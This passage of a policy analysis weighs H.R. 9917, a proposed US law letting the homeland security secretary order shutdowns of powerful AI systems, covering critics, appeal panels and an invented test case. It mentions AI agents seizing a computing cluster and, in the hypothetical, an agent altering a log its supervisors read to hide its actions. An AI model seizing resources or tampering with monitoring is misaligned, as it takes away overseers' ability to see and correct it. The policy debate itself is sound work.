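Supporters also want to make sure that companies can carry out a shutdown order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, notes in Lieu's press release that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, expects companies with reliable controls to release products faster and win more customers. That may be true where customers can compare products, but they cannot judge the controls on a model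 that a company does not release.

The press release cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is weaker evidence for the bill than it looks, because someone can want every model to have an off switch without wanting the homeland security secretary to control its use.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake, according to Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*. Arab 48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that Lieu cited Clark's call in support of his bill, but that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the bill. Clark's remark is good evidence that a leading developer wants some way to slow down, but it does not show that Anthropic would accept these triggers or an order without an end date.

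### The case against

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is reasonably clear about who would use them, because it names the secretary and the officials he must consult. It is only partly clear about what they would shut off, since the status of unreleased models is uncertain. The criticism is right about when a shutdown would be justified, because the bill's trigger covers both stolen model weights and a coding agent's mistake, which gives the secretary too much discretion.

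That choice worries people who fear political misuse. The Cato Institute made this objection to the June order. A new statute would not remove an administration's temptation to stop a model whose answers it dislikes, but it could make misuse harder, because the secretary would have to identify a covered incident, report it to Congress and defend the order in court. However, the bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress, and it exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from disclosure laws, so outsiders might wait a long time to learn whether the incident was real.

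Rand Paul objected that users could be harmed, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The $100 million and $500 million thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exempt most makers of medical software, but their products may run on a large developer's model and would stop working if that model were shut down. Backups need to be ready before an emergency, so CISA should require the less drastic options that the bill only directs it to consider.

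Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring to shutdown powers, Giella reports. The events of July partly support him, because OpenAI did shut its agents down and its worst mistakes were in interpreting its own monitoring. But the agents had already seized a computing cluster, and monitoring cannot help if a company sees the danger and decides to carry on. Congress should require monitoring and create a shutdown power. If it can pass only one law soon, fast incident reporting would do more good, because without it officials may learn of an incident too late to use a shutdown power.

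### An independent reviewer and published procedures

Some proposals would create a body with the expertise that CISA lacks. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill for a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which makes it much harder to pass. Euro.cz mentions a more modest plan in Congress to have auditors accredited by the Commerce Department test the most advanced systems. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Auditors who already knew a company's systems could tell the secretary within hours whether a shutdown order made sense.

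Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks and possible safeguards first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. A committee could settle the disputed definitions, but Congress does not need to wait for the committee before requiring companies to keep a working off switch.

The National Transportation Safety Board is a good model for appeals because it is separate from the agency that issues the order and must rule quickly. A small panel of technical experts and judges with security clearances could hear appeals of AI shutdown orders. It could decide within five days whether the emergency was real, then review the order every two or three weeks and lift it once the danger had passed. This would protect the company without letting it delay the shutdown.

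Published procedures would help even without a new agency. H.R. 9917 would require CISA to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, but its binding rules would be due after 90 days, so companies would have to comply before they saw the guidance. CISA should reverse that order. It should publish the triggers, the range of measures and the appeal process, but keep contact details and technical plans private, because hackers or an AI agent with internet access could use the plans.

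### The proposals in the invented case

| Proposal | An unreleased model | A deployer that did not train the model | Damage of $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably covered, but only if the developer also sells a model that brings it within the bill | Covered only if it offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million from it | Enough, because concealment counts without any damage |
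| AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy described it | Not covered, because the duty applies to models for sale | No clear duty | No effect, because the company decides when to stop |
| British data-centre amendment | Release should not matter, but the machines must be in the UK | It should not matter who trained the model | Depends on the final trigger |

Suppose H.R. 9917 had been in force on Monday 7 December. Training the model might have taken 100,000 chips about five months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $700 million, far above the $100 million threshold. The developer has $2 billion in revenue, but none from this model. The secretary could probably act if the developer earned at least $500 million from another model that was also expensive enough to qualify. If all its revenue came from cheaper models, he could not, even though the agent would be just as dangerous.

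The trigger is easier to apply. The agent altered a log that its supervisors read, which is concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and it was doing research at the time, not being tested.

The developer's own report would not be due until 22 December. The secretary might still hear from the FBI on Monday evening, after the parcel company's call, and order a pause at 09:00 on Tuesday, three days before California's restraining order. The developer would have until 09:00 on Thursday to ask him to reconsider, and he would have to answer within five days of the request. If the developer refused to pause until the judge's order on Friday, it could face a penalty of about $60 million.

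If a small logistics firm were running the agent instead, it would earn too little for the secretary to give it orders. If the firm used the model through the developer's hosted service, he could order a covered developer to suspend the firm's account. But if the firm ran its own copy of the weights on rented machines, as in the Brown University white paper's scenario, suspending the account would not stop the agent. The bill would need to let the secretary give orders to whoever operates the system, as the FAA did with the airlines, and to the data centre that houses it.
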